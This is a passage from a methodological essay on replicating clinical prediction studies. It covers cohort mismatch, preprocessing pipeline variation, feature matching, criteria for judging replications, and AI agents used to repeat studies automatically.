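The patients who progressed and those who did not had the same mix of stages, so stage could not directly help either team's models. Stage could affect the AUC only if white matter predicts progression better at one stage than at the other. Suppose white matter predicts perfectly at stage 1 and no better than chance at stage 2, and that the overall AUC is roughly the average of the two stages' AUCs, weighted by number of patients. The AUC would then be 0.83 with the original mix and 0.72 with the new one. Even this extreme assumption explains a fall of only about 0.1, and the actual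 fall was 0.27.

The average age was about 61 in all four groups, so age is unlikely to be the explanation either. If Arafe and colleagues had insisted on the original scanner model, as the published criteria specified, their cohort would have been less like the original in age and stage. The 24 patients they found that way were all at stage 2 and on average five to seven years older than the original patients.

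### Rebuilding cohorts from published descriptions

These problems also occur outside Parkinson's disease and brain imaging. In *Reproducibility in critical care*, Johnson, Pollard and Mark (2017) tried to rebuild the cohorts of 28 studies that predicted deaths among intensive care patients. All the studies used MIMIC, a public database from a Boston hospital, and the rebuilt cohorts came from a version with more than 50,000 admissions. In half of the studies' 38 experiments, the rebuilt cohort was at least 25% larger or smaller than the published one. The biggest gap was 11,767 patients, in a study that reported a cohort of 10,202.

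Johnson and colleagues then trained their own models on the rebuilt cohorts, using a standard set of simple features. The table shows some of their gradient boosting results.

| Original study and outcome | Patients, published and rebuilt | Deaths, published and rebuilt | AUC, published and rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Che and colleagues, death in hospital | 4,000 and 4,000 | 13.9% and 14.4% | 0.84 and 0.85 |
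| Grnarova and colleagues, death in hospital | 31,244 and 29,572 | 13.8% and 12.5% | 0.96 and 0.98 |
| Grnarova and colleagues, death within 30 days of discharge | 31,244 and 29,572 | 3.7% and 16.4% | 0.86 and 0.96 |
| Hug and Szolovits, death within 30 days of leaving intensive care | 10,066 and 10,696 | 17.0% and 6.4% | 0.88 and 0.85 |

The study by Che and colleagues used a fixed set of 4,000 patients that organisers had prepared for a competition, so there was little room for error. The two rows for Grnarova and colleagues cover the same patients, but the AUCs are close only where the death rates are close. For deaths after discharge, the original team had probably left out everyone who died in hospital. Johnson and colleagues suspect that several studies of later deaths made this exclusion, and suggest that the researchers may have thought it too obvious to mention. Including these patients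 makes the task easier, because the features covered the whole hospital stay and could include a dying patient's last measurements.

Johnson and colleagues call the cohort of Hug and Szolovits one of the most faithfully rebuilt, thanks to a detailed description in a PhD thesis. The rebuilt cohort was similar in size to the original, but its death rate was less than half the published one. A similar number of patients therefore does not guarantee a similar cohort or even the same definition of the outcome.

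One study included only patients aged 65 or over who had left hospital alive. Gradient boosting had an AUC of 0.80 on the rebuilt cohort, the lowest for any outcome other than death in hospital. A narrower age range should lower the AUC, but leaving out the hospital deaths probably contributed.

Johnson and colleagues matched or beat the published AUC in 82% of cases using untuned gradient boosting. They think this suggests that careful data extraction matters more than researchers tend to assume, but acknowledge that the different cohorts make the comparison harder to interpret. This is a serious problem because some of the rebuilt tasks were easier.

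Johnson and colleagues consider public code the simplest remedy, but only three of the 28 papers came with it. Partly in response to their findings, *ACES* (2024) presents software that extracts cohorts automatically. *Leveraging MIMIC Datasets for Better Digital Health* (2025) still lists inconsistent cohort definitions among the main obstacles to reproducing MIMIC studies.

### Diverse populations and brain scans

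Traits other than age and severity can also affect a score. In *Population heterogeneity in clinical cohorts affects the predictive accuracy of brain imaging*, Benkarim, Paquola and colleagues combined several traits into one propensity score per person and used it to measure how diverse a group was. In scans of 297 people from an autism database and 551 from a study of young people's mental health, both cross-validated accuracy and the brain patterns the models used for prediction depended on this diversity.

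*Brain–phenotype models fail for individuals who defy sample stereotypes* (Greene, Shen and colleagues, 2022) shows one way this can happen. The study used functional connectivity to classify people as high or low scorers on 16 cognitive tests, and the models beat chance on 14. They consistently misclassified some people, whichever task those people had done in the scanner, and the pattern recurred in two other datasets.

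The people the models misclassified tended not to fit the social and clinical profile that went with high or low scores in that cohort. If most high scorers in a study have more education, for example, a model may partly learn to detect education, and then misclassify high scorers with less of it. The model's overall score therefore depends on what proportion of the cohort fits the profile. Suppose a model is right for 80% of those who fit and 30% of those who don't. Its accuracy is 70% in a cohort where four in five people fit, and 60% where three in five do.

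A narrower range of severity can lower a model's score even when the relationship it learned is correct. The problem is more awkward when the model has learned a pattern specific to its training cohort, because a lower score elsewhere then reflects a real fault in the model.

### Measuring how different two cohorts are

Comparing cohorts one trait at a time can miss differences in how traits combine. To distinguish tests on similar patients from tests on different ones, Debray and colleagues suggest training a second model to predict, from each person's features and outcome, whether that person belongs to the original cohort or the new one. If this model's AUC is about 0.5, it can barely tell the cohorts apart.

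One test of this used a model for diagnosing deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in the leg. The model had an AUC of 0.79 in the 1,295 patients used to build it.

| New cohort | AUC of the membership model | AUC for diagnosing clots |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Second | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Third | 0.68 | 0.85 |

The diagnostic model scored higher in the two cohorts that were least like the original. Predicted risks varied more in those cohorts, which makes patients easier to tell apart. The higher scores in the last column alone are therefore not evidence that the model had improved.

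The same idea, applied to the Parkinson's data, again shows that the baseline figures are odd. If baseline severity was roughly normally distributed, it would distinguish the original Year 4 cohort from the matched one with an AUC of about 0.67. But the AUC cannot exceed 0.55 for two lists that share 30 of 33 patients, with the same scores.

Fitting a full membership model requires data on individual patients from both studies, which database rules often forbid researchers to share. Debray and colleagues show that the averages of the features and the covariances between them can be enough, though they will miss subtle differences. They also ask researchers to publish the mean and standard deviation of the linear predictor, the weighted sum of features from which a logistic regression calculates risk, which takes one line in a paper. Researchers have since used the membership model in practice,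 for instance in *Predicting prolonged work absence due to musculoskeletal disorders*, but like any other model it can overfit in a small cohort.

### Adjusting for the difference

The most direct adjustment is to choose new patients who match the original ones, but this excludes many patients. When Arafe and colleagues required the same medication state at both ratings, they could find only 51 patients per group instead of 72, and the groups then differed in average age by more than three years.

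Reweighting keeps every patient but counts some more than others. To restore the original mix of stages in the white matter study, each stage 1 patient would count 47/32 = 1.47 times and each stage 2 patient 25/40 = 0.63 times. The 72 patients per group would then give about as much precision as 61 equally weighted patients, which is a modest loss. With many traits, researchers can derive the weights from a membership model, as in the propensity-weighted measures that Debray helped to develop. But reweighting can't restore the original mix if a cohort has no patients at one of the stages, as with the cohort from the original scanner model, which had nobody at stage 1.

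Researchers can also leave the new cohort as it is and calculate the score to expect in it. *External validity of risk models* (Vergouwe, Moons and Steyerberg, 2010) proposed using such expected scores as benchmarks, and *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* (Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg, 2016) tested them.

1. Use the frozen model to calculate a risk for every new patient.
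2. Invent an outcome for each patient at random, using that risk as the probability.
3. Calculate the AUC of the predicted risks for the invented outcomes.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 100 times and take the average.

The benchmark is the AUC the model would have in the new patients if its predicted risks were exactly right. In one simulation, Nieboer and colleagues made the new patients less varied but kept the predictor's effect the same. The AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.88, matching the benchmark of about 0.88, so the model was still correct. In another, the new patients varied more but the predictor had a weaker effect. The AUC stayed at 0.92, as it would in a seemingly perfect replication, but was below the benchmark of 0.96.

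One model uses age, movement and pupil reactions to predict death within six months of a brain injury. Its AUC was 0.71 in the trial used to build it and ranged from 0.64 to 0.85 in 14 other studies.

| Study | Actual AUC | Benchmark | AUC after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLIN | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| HIT II | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| APOE | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.85 |

The model's AUC is nearly the same in SLIN and HIT II, slightly below the original, but for different reasons. The lower AUC in SLIN is explained by its patients being more alike. Patients in HIT II were more varied, which should have made the AUC much higher, so the model's coefficients did not fit them well. In APOE, the predictors worked better than the model implied.

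The benchmark accounts only for differences in the features that the model uses. It also assumes that the predicted risks are correct, so it will be too high for an overfitted model whose risks are too extreme. It requires a frozen model, so it doesn't apply to most of the Parkinson's comparisons, where the researchers retrained everything. The earlier calculation with a slope of 0.78 is a rough equivalent for R², but its accuracy depends on the assumed slope and error.

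For severity scores, the easiest safeguard is to report RMSE next to R². If R² falls while RMSE stays the same, the patients' scores probably vary less. At Year 1, the spread of follow-up severity was almost the same in the original and matched cohorts, and the best fALFF model's RMSE fell from 14.3 to 11.6 points, so the higher R² reflects smaller errors. But a low RMSE can mislead when scores vary little. In a cohort whose severity scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, predicting the average for every patient gives an RMSE of about 10, which is lower than that of any of these models. Readers therefore also need the standard deviation of the outcome.

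## Whether changed preprocessing and features still test the same claim

Even with the right patients, a second team often has to process the data differently. It may lack the original code or have to compute the features with another program. When the score then changes, researchers disagree about whether the repeat tested the original finding.

### A harder test or a different question

A disease doesn't depend on which software a laboratory uses, so if a model predicts severity only after one particular sequence of processing steps, its score probably comes from a quirk of those steps. On this view, changing the preprocessing is a useful test, because repeating every step would also repeat the quirk.

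A model's score may depend partly on noise that happens to be informative. *Same Brain, Different Prediction* (2026), a study of electrical recordings from the scalp (EEG), cites an experiment in which Del Pup and colleagues trained 4,800 models on six tasks. Light filtering often led to better predictions than thorough cleaning, which suggests that the artefacts carried useful information. Head movement could be similarly informative in Parkinson's disease. Of the 102 patients that Germani and colleagues found, 80 moved their heads by more than half a millimetre between successive images at least once. If sicker patients move more, a model could partly predict severity from traces of movement in the scans. Better cleaning would then lower the score, and the drop would be evidence against the original claim.

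The opposing view is that a changed pipeline may measure something else, or measure the same thing badly, so its failure is no evidence about the original result. *Systematic evaluation of fMRI data-processing pipelines for consistent functional connectomics* (Luppi, Gellersen and colleagues, 2024) compared 768 ways of turning functional MRI into a network of connected brain regions. The criteria for a good pipeline included giving similar networks for two scans of the same person, detecting the effect of an anaesthetic and being unaffected by head movement. Most pipelines failed at least one criterion. Some found a significant effect in the wrong direction, and found it again in a second dataset. A replication that reuses the original pipeline can therefore repeat its error, while one that switches to a poor pipeline can miss a real effect.

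The two sides would mostly agree if they knew the new pipeline measured the same thing as the original, and at least as well. Germani and colleagues require a replication to use "comparable" methods, but admit the word is ambiguous.

### Changing the image processing in the functional MRI study

Germani and colleagues changed one processing step at a time and kept the rest of their main workflow. They flagged a change as large if it moved the average R² across the 12 model and atlas combinations by more than 0.15.

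| Change | What it does | Large changes reported |
|---|---|---|
| Segmentation with FSL instead of AFNI | Uses another program to locate white matter and fluid, whose signals the team removes as noise | None |
| No segmentation | Locates them with the same standard template for everyone | Year 4, fALFF (lower) |
| fMRIPrep | Replaces most of the processing with a widely used standard pipeline | Baseline |
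| No Z-scoring | Keeps each patient's overall level instead of rescaling every map to an average of zero | None |
| ALFF instead of fALFF | Measures the strength of slow fluctuations, not their share of all fluctuations | Years 1 and 4 (lower) |

Some of the best scores changed more than the averages did. Without Z-scoring, the best R² for ReHo at baseline rose from 0.124 to 0.374. The original was 0.304, so the only best score that had been too low now counts as a success under the tolerance of 0.15. With ALFF, the best baseline score rose from 0.205 to 0.325, compared with 0.242 for fALFF in the original study.

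It isn't clear which version of ReHo is closer to the original. Nguyen and colleagues described Z-scored maps in their paper, but their public code did not include that step, so Germani and colleagues added it. The run without Z-scoring may vary the original method or accidentally return to it. This run also adds 12 scores to choose from, so the agreement would be weak evidence if researchers had picked this version after seeing the results.

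Image processing mattered less at Years 1 and 2, where baseline severity accounted for most of the predictive performance. If severity and other clinical variables gave an R² of 0.54 and the scans raised it to 0.56, a pipeline that destroyed all the information in the scans would lower R² by only 0.02. The stable scores in those years are therefore poor evidence that the imaging results are robust to changes in image processing.

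ALFF at Year 1 is an exception, but the model may have done worse there because it overfit its more than one hundred scan features, rather than because information was lost. At baseline and Year 4, the models relied more on the scans and already scored low, so changes to the processing had more effect.

### Replacing commercial software

In the white matter study, Arafe and colleagues had to replace the seven features from GE Healthcare's A.K. software with five from PyRadiomics, as the table shows.

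| Original feature | Direction and distance | Closest match |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | All directions, 1 | Joint entropy |
| Run length non-uniformity | 45°, 7 | Run length non-uniformity |
| Correlation | 45°, 1 | Correlation |
| Haralick correlation | 90°, 4 | Correlation |
| Haralick correlation | All directions, 7 | Correlation |
| Short run emphasis | 0°, 7 | Short run low grey level emphasis |
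| Inertia | All directions, 4 | Contrast |

A.K. calculated each feature for a specific direction and distance, while PyRadiomics averaged over directions, so three measures of how brightness is correlated across shorter and longer distances became one number. The substitute for short run emphasis also gives extra weight to dark areas.

A rough calculation shows how much a poor match could matter. Suppose the original AUC of 0.795 was correct, and the new features give the original model's score plus unrelated noise. If the old and new scores correlate at r within each group of patients, and both are normally distributed, the expected AUC is

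AUC = Φ(0.824 × r)

where Φ is again the share of a standard normal distribution below a value, and 0.824 is the value that gives 0.795 when r is 1.

| Correlation between old and new scores | Expected AUC |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.795 |
| 0.8 | 0.745 |
| 0.5 | 0.66 |
| 0.2 | 0.57 |

The correlation would have to be about 0.07 to explain the whole fall to 0.523, and that seems too low for features that measure similar textures. But with 44 test patients, 0.523 is only 1.7 standard errors below 0.66. A moderate correlation and chance could together produce the result, even without differences between the cohorts.

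The failure therefore shows that these five features did not predict progression in this cohort, but leaves open whether the original seven did so in the original cohort. Arafe and colleagues suggest that the original score may have been a sampling fluke, but only "if the PyRadiomics features are indeed equivalent". The original team could test this equivalence without sharing their software, by running both programs on the same scans and publishing the correlations.

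Arafe and colleagues also tried the volumes of 13 brain regions, mostly grey matter, which other researchers had linked to Parkinson's and similar diseases. Even a high AUC would have supported the claim that these volumes predict progression, not that white matter texture does.

### One dataset, many analyses

The most direct evidence on processing choices comes from giving many teams the same data. In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues (2020) sent functional MRI scans of 108 people making risky decisions to 70 teams. Each team tested nine hypotheses about activity in particular brain regions, and no two teams used the same workflow.

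| Hypotheses | Teams that reported a significant effect |
|---|---|
| One | 84% |
| Five | 21–37% |
| Three | 6% |

On average, 20% of teams disagreed with the majority (the maximum possible is 50%). The teams' maps of brain activity were more alike than their conclusions. When the researchers pooled the maps, they found support for four hypotheses, whereas a majority vote would have supported only one. Many of the negative answers therefore came from analyses that missed an effect found in the pooled maps, which is a good reason not to treat one failed repeat as a refutation.

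In the same study, some teams changed the analysis in a way that tested a different claim. For two hypotheses, seven teams produced maps that were negatively correlated with those of the main group. Four of these teams had not properly separated the brain's response to a possible gain from its general activity during the task, so it would be a mistake to count their answers as evidence about the response to gains.

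Different teams sometimes draw mostly the same conclusions from the same data. In *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience*, 38 teams analysed the same infrared recordings of blood oxygen, and at least 80% of them agreed on five of seven group-level hypotheses.

These teams tested for effects and did not train predictive models. Li, Ai and colleagues, in *Moving Beyond Processing and Analysis-Related Variation in Neuroscience*, come closer to the prediction problem. They processed the same scans of 29 people with five standard pipelines that were meant to do much the same thing, then measured functional connectivity. They compared the results using the intraclass correlation (ICC), roughly the share of the variation in a measurement that comes from real differences between people:

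ICC = variance between people / (variance between people + variance from the pipelines)

An ICC of 1 means the pipelines give identical values. The three most similar pipelines had ICCs of 0.74 to 0.82 with one another, and the least similar had ICCs of 0.50 to 0.61 with the rest. When models predicted each person's sex from the results, the predictions depended on the pipeline for 62% of people. In scans from another project, the figure was 35%.

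Small choices contributed to this, including the version of the standard brain template used to align the scans. Germani and colleagues had to guess the template because the original paper did not name it. Li and colleagues also showed that such differences can be removed. When they rebuilt three of the pipelines in a single program and matched the settings, the median ICC between each copy and its original was above 0.98.

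*Replicability of Functional Brain Networks* found that the choice of pipeline and brain atlas changed the measured connectivity, while a common frequency filter had little effect. Most of the variation between pipelines came from one, NIAK, which nobody maintains any more.

Differences between pipelines can also be mistaken for differences between people. Germani, Rolland and colleagues (2025) showed in *On the validity of fMRI mega-analyses using data processed with different pipelines* that comparing groups whose data were processed with different pipelines can create false positives. They used brain activity maps that 24 pipelines had produced for 1,080 people. The same problem arises when a frozen model is applied to scans from a new hospital that processes them differently.

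Using a single pipeline everywhere does not fully solve the problem. Griffanti, Rolinski and colleagues (2016), in *Challenges in the reproducibility of clinical studies with resting state fMRI*, blamed poor reproducibility largely on differing analysis settings and examined the effect of those settings in early Parkinson's disease. But *Exploring the reproducibility of functional connectivity alterations in Parkinson's disease* used the same workflow for three datasets and still found no reproducible changes. Results often differed even between random subsets of a single dataset, so small samples or differences between patients must also have contributed.

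### Predicting under many pipelines

In a multiverse analysis, researchers run every reasonable combination of processing choices and report all the results. For example, four ways to clean the data, three atlases and two models make 24 combinations.

*A guided multiverse study of neuroimaging analyses* (Dafflon, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) and *The Comet Toolbox* (Burkhardt and Gießing, 2026) did this for predictions from functional connectivity.

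| Study | Outcome | Pipelines | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafflon and colleagues | Age | 544 | Average error of 2.22 to 2.62 years |
| Dafflon and colleagues | Autism | Four preprocessing methods, combined with other choices | AUC of 0.4 to 0.7 |
| Burkhardt and Gießing | Autism | 192 | Accuracy from near chance to about 70% |

These ranges are wider than the usual disagreement because they show only the extremes. In Dafflon and colleagues' autism analysis, the AUCs averaged 0.65 with a standard deviation of 0.06. Two teams that each picked one of these pipelines at random would typically get AUCs about 0.06 × √2 = 0.08 apart, even with the same patients. For age, the same calculation gives a difference of only 0.07 years, less than a month. How much preprocessing matters therefore depends heavily on what the model predicts.

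Multiverse analysis has become easier to automate. *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026) describes a platform on which an AI coding agent expanded a study of brain connectivity in schizophrenia into 480 analyses. None of the three hypotheses held in every analysis.

Rejecting a finding because it fails in some part of a multiverse of pipelines would be too strict. As *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* points out, same data meta-analysis assumes that all the pipelines are correct. Luppi and colleagues provide strong evidence against that assumption, at least for brain networks. Burkhardt and Gießing warn that poorly justified options can hide a plausible effect, yet one of the four pipelines in their example is NIAK. They meant the example only to demonstrate the software, but its lowest accuracies may reflect outdated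 processing more than autism.

Ozenne, Nørgaard and colleagues (2025), in *A sensitivity analysis of preprocessing pipelines*, offer tests for two hypotheses. Rejecting the hypothesis that no pipeline has an effect shows that the effect appears in at least one. Rejecting the hypothesis that at least one pipeline has no effect shows that the effect appears in all of them. People who want to test a claim by varying the preprocessing need the second result, which a single bad pipeline can prevent.

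### When the same features must matter again

Under a stricter standard, the new model should rely on the same features as the old one. This matters if the original researchers named particular brain regions as signs of the disease.

Neither Parkinson's repeat meets this requirement. For fALFF at baseline, the most important region in the new model was the left postcentral area, which was not on the original list. For ReHo at baseline, some of the mismatches were small. For example, the original model used the right middle cingulum and the new one used the left.

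The comparison is also not quite fair. Germani and colleagues measured importance by coefficient size in linear models and by how much each feature improved the splits in tree models. At baseline, the best ReHo model had changed from a tree model to a linear one, and the best fALFF model used a different atlas.

Models can also get equal scores from different features when those features are correlated. Suppose all variables have a standard deviation of one, and the left and right halves of a brain region correlate at 0.95 with each other and at 0.50 with severity.

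| Model | Weight, left | Weight, right | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left half only | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Right half only | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Both halves | 0.256 | 0.256 | 0.256 |

The three models predict almost equally well, but a list of important features would include the left half, the right half or both, depending on the model. In a linear regression on 82 patients, each weight in the last row has a standard error of about 0.31, so the weight for the left half would be negative in about one sample in five. The sum of the two weights is 0.51 and is much more stable, with a standard error of 0.10.

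In the white matter study, Arafe and colleagues used the original method to select seven of the 56 PyRadiomics features. The method favors features that are related to the outcome but not to each other, so it tends to keep one of several similar features and drop the rest. It selected none of the five matched features in any of the three cohorts, though seven features drawn at random from 56 would miss all five about half the time. The method was also unstable within the repeat, since it selected only two features in all three cohorts, and the original list may have been just as unstable.

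Can, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *A Scientific Claim Stability Framework for Evaluating MRI Morphometry Pipelines*, separate two kinds of agreement. One is whether two analyses rank all the brain regions similarly by how strongly each is related to the outcome. The other is the overlap between their lists of top regions:

overlap = regions on both lists / regions on either list

One study used two programs, FreeSurfer and FastSurfer, to measure brain volumes on the same scans. In the main analysis, the programs' rankings of brain regions agreed closely, but their top regions hardly overlapped, and the study classed all eight comparisons as fragile. The size of the disagreement depended on whether the analysis adjusted for how the scans were made. When many regions have nearly equal associations, a tiny change in the measurements can replace most of the regions on a short list of the top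 ones, so low overlap alone is weak evidence that a region doesn't matter.

It is fairer to group related regions before comparing them, as Can and colleagues do when two atlases don't match. For maps of brain activity, FORRT's handbook chapter *Field-Specific Replication Challenges* lists several definitions of "the same place": the original peak, a sphere around it, the anatomical region or the whole area that was originally significant. None suits every part of the brain. For example, a 15 mm sphere may cover far more than a small structure and only part of a large one.

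A claim about a brain region fails if the region and its close correlates no longer help prediction, even if the model still predicts well. In the example, removing only the left half of the region lowers R² from 0.256 to 0.25, which is little evidence about whether that half matters. If removing both halves made no difference in a large new cohort, and neither half was related to severity on its own, the claim about the region would have failed. If the model still predicted well from other regions, whether the two studies agreed in interpretation, in Gundersen's sense, would depend on whether the original conclusion was about prediction or about that region.

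### A working rule

Before repeating a study, researchers can write down the quantity that the original claim is about. They can then run the old and new methods on the same scans. If both methods measure that quantity and their results agree with an ICC above 0.9, which Li and colleagues treat as the commonly accepted standard, the repeat tests the same claim with a different method. Otherwise, it tests a different or broader claim.

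| Change | Same quantity? | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| FSL instead of AFNI segmentation | Yes | Variation, if the resulting maps agree |
| ALFF instead of fALFF | Only if the claim is about slow fluctuations in general | Different study of fALFF |
| PyRadiomics instead of A.K. | Roughly, but without direction and distance | Unclear until someone compares the programs |
| Region volumes instead of texture | No | Different study |

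One objection is that an ICC threshold of 0.9 is too strict. Li and colleagues compared five standard pipelines and no two reached it, so switching between them would always count as a different study. Someone who claims that functional connectivity predicts a disease presumably doesn't mean only connectivity computed by one program. A study using any pipeline that passes independent checks should therefore count as a test of that broad claim, even if the pipeline's ICC with the original is 0.7.

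Agreement also doesn't show that either version is right. If the original pipeline left head movement in the data, a better one might disagree with it for that reason, and the rule would wrongly exclude its result as coming from a different study. Checks like those of Luppi and colleagues help because they don't use the prediction score. A new pipeline that gives more consistent results for the same person and is less affected by movement is a fair test, however much it differs from the old one.

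The rule also lets the original researchers excuse a failed repeat, because they could say that their claim was only about one program's features. In *Reply to Engzell* (2023), Breznau and Rinke, who ran a social science study that gave many teams the same hypothesis and data, agree with a critic that researchers need to specify hypotheses and measurements carefully. For a repeat study, the fairest standard is the wording of the original paper. If the original researchers wrote that white matter texture predicts progression, they can't object to other reasonable measures of texture, although they can still ask for evidence that a particular substitute measures it well.

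## Whether to use one criterion or several

Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, repeated studies from 164 papers in fields such as psychology and economics. They judged the repeats by 13 measures of success, and the share of papers that replicated ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%, depending on the measure.

The table shows the results for five of these measures. It also shows each measure's result for a typical pair of studies built from the project's median figures, in which a correlation of 0.25 in 206 people is followed by one of 0.10 in 545 people.

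| Measure of success | Papers that passed | Typical pair |
|---|---|---|
| Effect is significant when both studies are pooled | 74.8% | Pass (p = 0.0001) |
| New effect is inside the 95% prediction interval | 51.2% | Pass, barely (0.09 to 0.39) |
| New effect is significant in the same direction | 49.3% | Pass (p = 0.02) |
| New effect is inside the original 95% confidence interval | 38.6% | Fail (0.12 to 0.37) |
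| Original effect is inside the new 95% confidence interval | 28.6% | Fail (0.02 to 0.18) |

Pooling gives the highest rate because it counts the original positive result again. The measure in the last row ignores the original study's sampling error, and the original estimate can easily fall outside the narrow interval of a large repeat study.

The measures often disagree about individual papers too. The median correlation between pairs of measures was 0.51. The highest, 0.98, was between statistical significance and the researchers' own opinion of whether the study had replicated, so the researchers apparently relied almost entirely on significance.

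Tyner and colleagues don't recommend one criterion for every case. They suggest pooling results only where it is safe to assume that the published results were not selectively reported, and comparing effect sizes where the exact size matters. They also argue that the verdict on any one study matters little in the long run, because evidence accumulates. That is less reassuring for medical prediction models, because most are repeated once at most.

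### A measure for each question

*A scoping review on metrics to quantify reproducibility*, by Heyard and colleagues (2025), covers 49 large replication projects and 95 methods papers. It lists 50 measures and the question each one answers. The sceptical p-value, for example, tests whether the replication should persuade someone who doubted the original study.

Heyard and colleagues conclude that no measure of reproducibility is best in general, citing a simulation study in which none performed best under every degree of publication bias. They say researchers should define their question before choosing a measure, but 26 of the 49 projects in the review did not clearly define reproducibility.

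The review collects 50 measures without judging their quality. With that many to choose from, a team that has already seen its results can probably find a defensible measure by which the prediction result replicated.

### The original study's own rule

Lakens, Leach and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to analyze a replication study* that the original study's claim should determine whether to use one criterion or several. If the original researchers claimed an effect because p was below 0.05, the new team should check whether new data support the same claim by the same rule. If the size of the effect was part of the claim, as Lakens and colleagues think it usually is, the team should also run an equivalence test, with a tolerance based on how large a difference matters.

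Their reasoning starts from the purpose of a significance test, which is to let researchers make claims while limiting how often they are wrong. When there is no real effect, a second study will be significant in the same direction only 2.5% of the time, so repeating the test exposes most false positives. The typical pair above would pass this first check but fail an equivalence test with a tolerance of 0.10. Readers could then conclude that the effect probably exists but hasn't been shown to be as large as reported, which is more useful than a single pass or fail.

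In a blog post, *There are 13 ways to analyse a replication study* (2026), Lakens objects that nobody would want 13 analyses of an original study, or the median of 13 verdicts on a replication. He accepts that the other measures are statistically legitimate but says they answer different questions. He claims in the post's full title that only one way is coherent, but in the last sentence he limits this claim to one philosophy of science. Someone who thinks statistics should measure degrees of belief could coherently choose a Bayesian measure.

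Both camps therefore start from the question, and they differ mainly over who chooses it. For judging a published study, Lakens and colleagues have the better argument, because their approach leaves the second team less room to choose a convenient question. However, reusing the original rule repeats any fault in it, such as ignoring a search among many models. In that case, the second team should also report the result under a corrected rule.

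### From hypothesis tests to prediction scores

The two-part test can be adapted fairly well to prediction results. A permutation test can replace the significance test, and an equivalence test can compare two values of R² or AUC. Pooling works poorly because an original score that was the best of many will inflate the combined score.

Prediction studies also often don't state a success criterion that a replication could reuse. They report a score and describe it as good, without saying what score would have been too low. The replicating team then has to infer the cutoff from the paper's wording.

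Retraining a model can hide a reversed effect. In a hypothesis test, an effect in the opposite direction counts as a failure, and almost 10% of the SCORE papers had a significant result in an opposing pattern. A retrained model, however, learns whichever direction it finds. If high activity in a brain region went with severe disease in the first cohort and mild disease in the second, both models could have an R² of 0.30. By a score-based criterion, this would be a perfect replication, although the two studies contradict each other. Applying the frozen first model to the second cohort would reveal the reversal, as would comparing the signs of the coefficients, at least in a simple linear model.

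Two of the 50 measures in the review, the drop in R² between subsamples and leave-one-out error, come from prediction. Both are calculated from the original study alone, so they estimate how well a result should generalise but can't be used to assess a completed replication attempt.

### Many results, one verdict

A machine-learning paper may report dozens of scores, but people usually want a single verdict on whether it replicated. In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) tried to rebuild the methods of 255 papers without looking at the authors' code. A paper passed if at least 75% of its claims held. If it compared algorithms, at least 90% of the new algorithm's rankings had to hold. Raff used agreement within 10% of the published numbers only as a last resort. By these rules, 162 papers (63.5%) passed.

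Putting claims before numbers is sensible, but the result depends on how claims are counted. Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, complain that Raff doesn't make clear how to count them. They instead count experiments, each defined as one method run on one dataset. An experiment agrees with the original if its results are identical or lead to the same conclusion. A paper is a success if all completed experiments agree, a partial success if only some do, and a failure if none do.

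One study spent up to 40 hours on each of 22 highly cited AI papers and reported six successes, five partial successes, six failures and five papers with no result. The labels in its table of papers do not match these totals, but applying the study's definitions to the percentages in the same table gives the reported totals. Those percentages can also be used to try other rules for classifying the results.

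| Rule | Papers that pass, out of 22 |
|---|---|
| At least one completed experiment agrees | 11 |
| At least 75% of completed experiments agree | 6 |
| All completed experiments agree | 6 |
| At least 75% of all the paper's experiments agree | 2 |

The same work gives a success rate of 50%, 27% or 9%, depending on what counts as success. One paper counts as a full success although the team completed only one of its ten experiments. Another counts as a partial success because one of eight completed experiments agreed. A third, with 34 of 46 experiments in agreement, falls one experiment short of the 75% mark.

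Requiring more results to agree makes a true finding less likely to count as replicated, as FORRT warns in its replication handbook. Suppose a study has eight target results, and each has an independent 80% chance of passing if the original claims are true. All eight will pass only 17% of the time, while at least six will pass 80% of the time. Accepting a single pass makes a false finding more likely to count as replicated. If every claim is false and each test has an independent 5% chance of passing, at least one of the eight will pass 34% of the time.

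Snelleman, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Reproducibility Has a Problem Statement Problem*, propose judging a repeat by the original study's hypotheses. They link each hypothesis to the experiments that test it, and a repeat succeeds to the extent that its results uphold the hypotheses. Forty experiments supporting one hypothesis then no longer outweigh a single experiment testing another. This approach is close to what Lakens and colleagues want and seems better than counting experiments.

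AI papers rarely state hypotheses, so someone has to write them afterwards. Snelleman and colleagues had a language model extract hypotheses from 20 papers. When asked to check them, the papers' authors changed 66%, though usually by only a few words. A few words can still change which test is needed, as with "scans predict severity" and "scans improve predictions of severity."

### Repeats by AI agents

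AI agents can now repeat studies in bulk, so somebody has to write down the rule for success. In *Large language model-based agents for automated research reproducibility* (Dobbins, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), a team of agents based on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, repeated five Alzheimer's studies using data from the same US database. The researchers took 35 findings from the abstracts. They counted a mean, median or percentage as a match if it was within 1 of the original, and a true-or-false finding as a match if the answer was the same.

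On average, the agents matched 53.2% of the findings in each study. The paper also gives a total of 25 out of 35, or 71.4%, without explaining the difference. The gap may arise because averaging by study gives a study with few findings as much weight as one with many.

The rule is much stricter for numbers than for directions. In one study, 71.6% of white participants and 57.9% of Black participants met certain criteria for mild cognitive impairment. The agents got 48.9% and 41.3%, so both numbers failed, but the direction passed because white participants still met the criteria more often. A tolerance of 1 is also stricter in some units than in others. An average follow-up of 411 days instead of 387 fails, although it is only 6% off.

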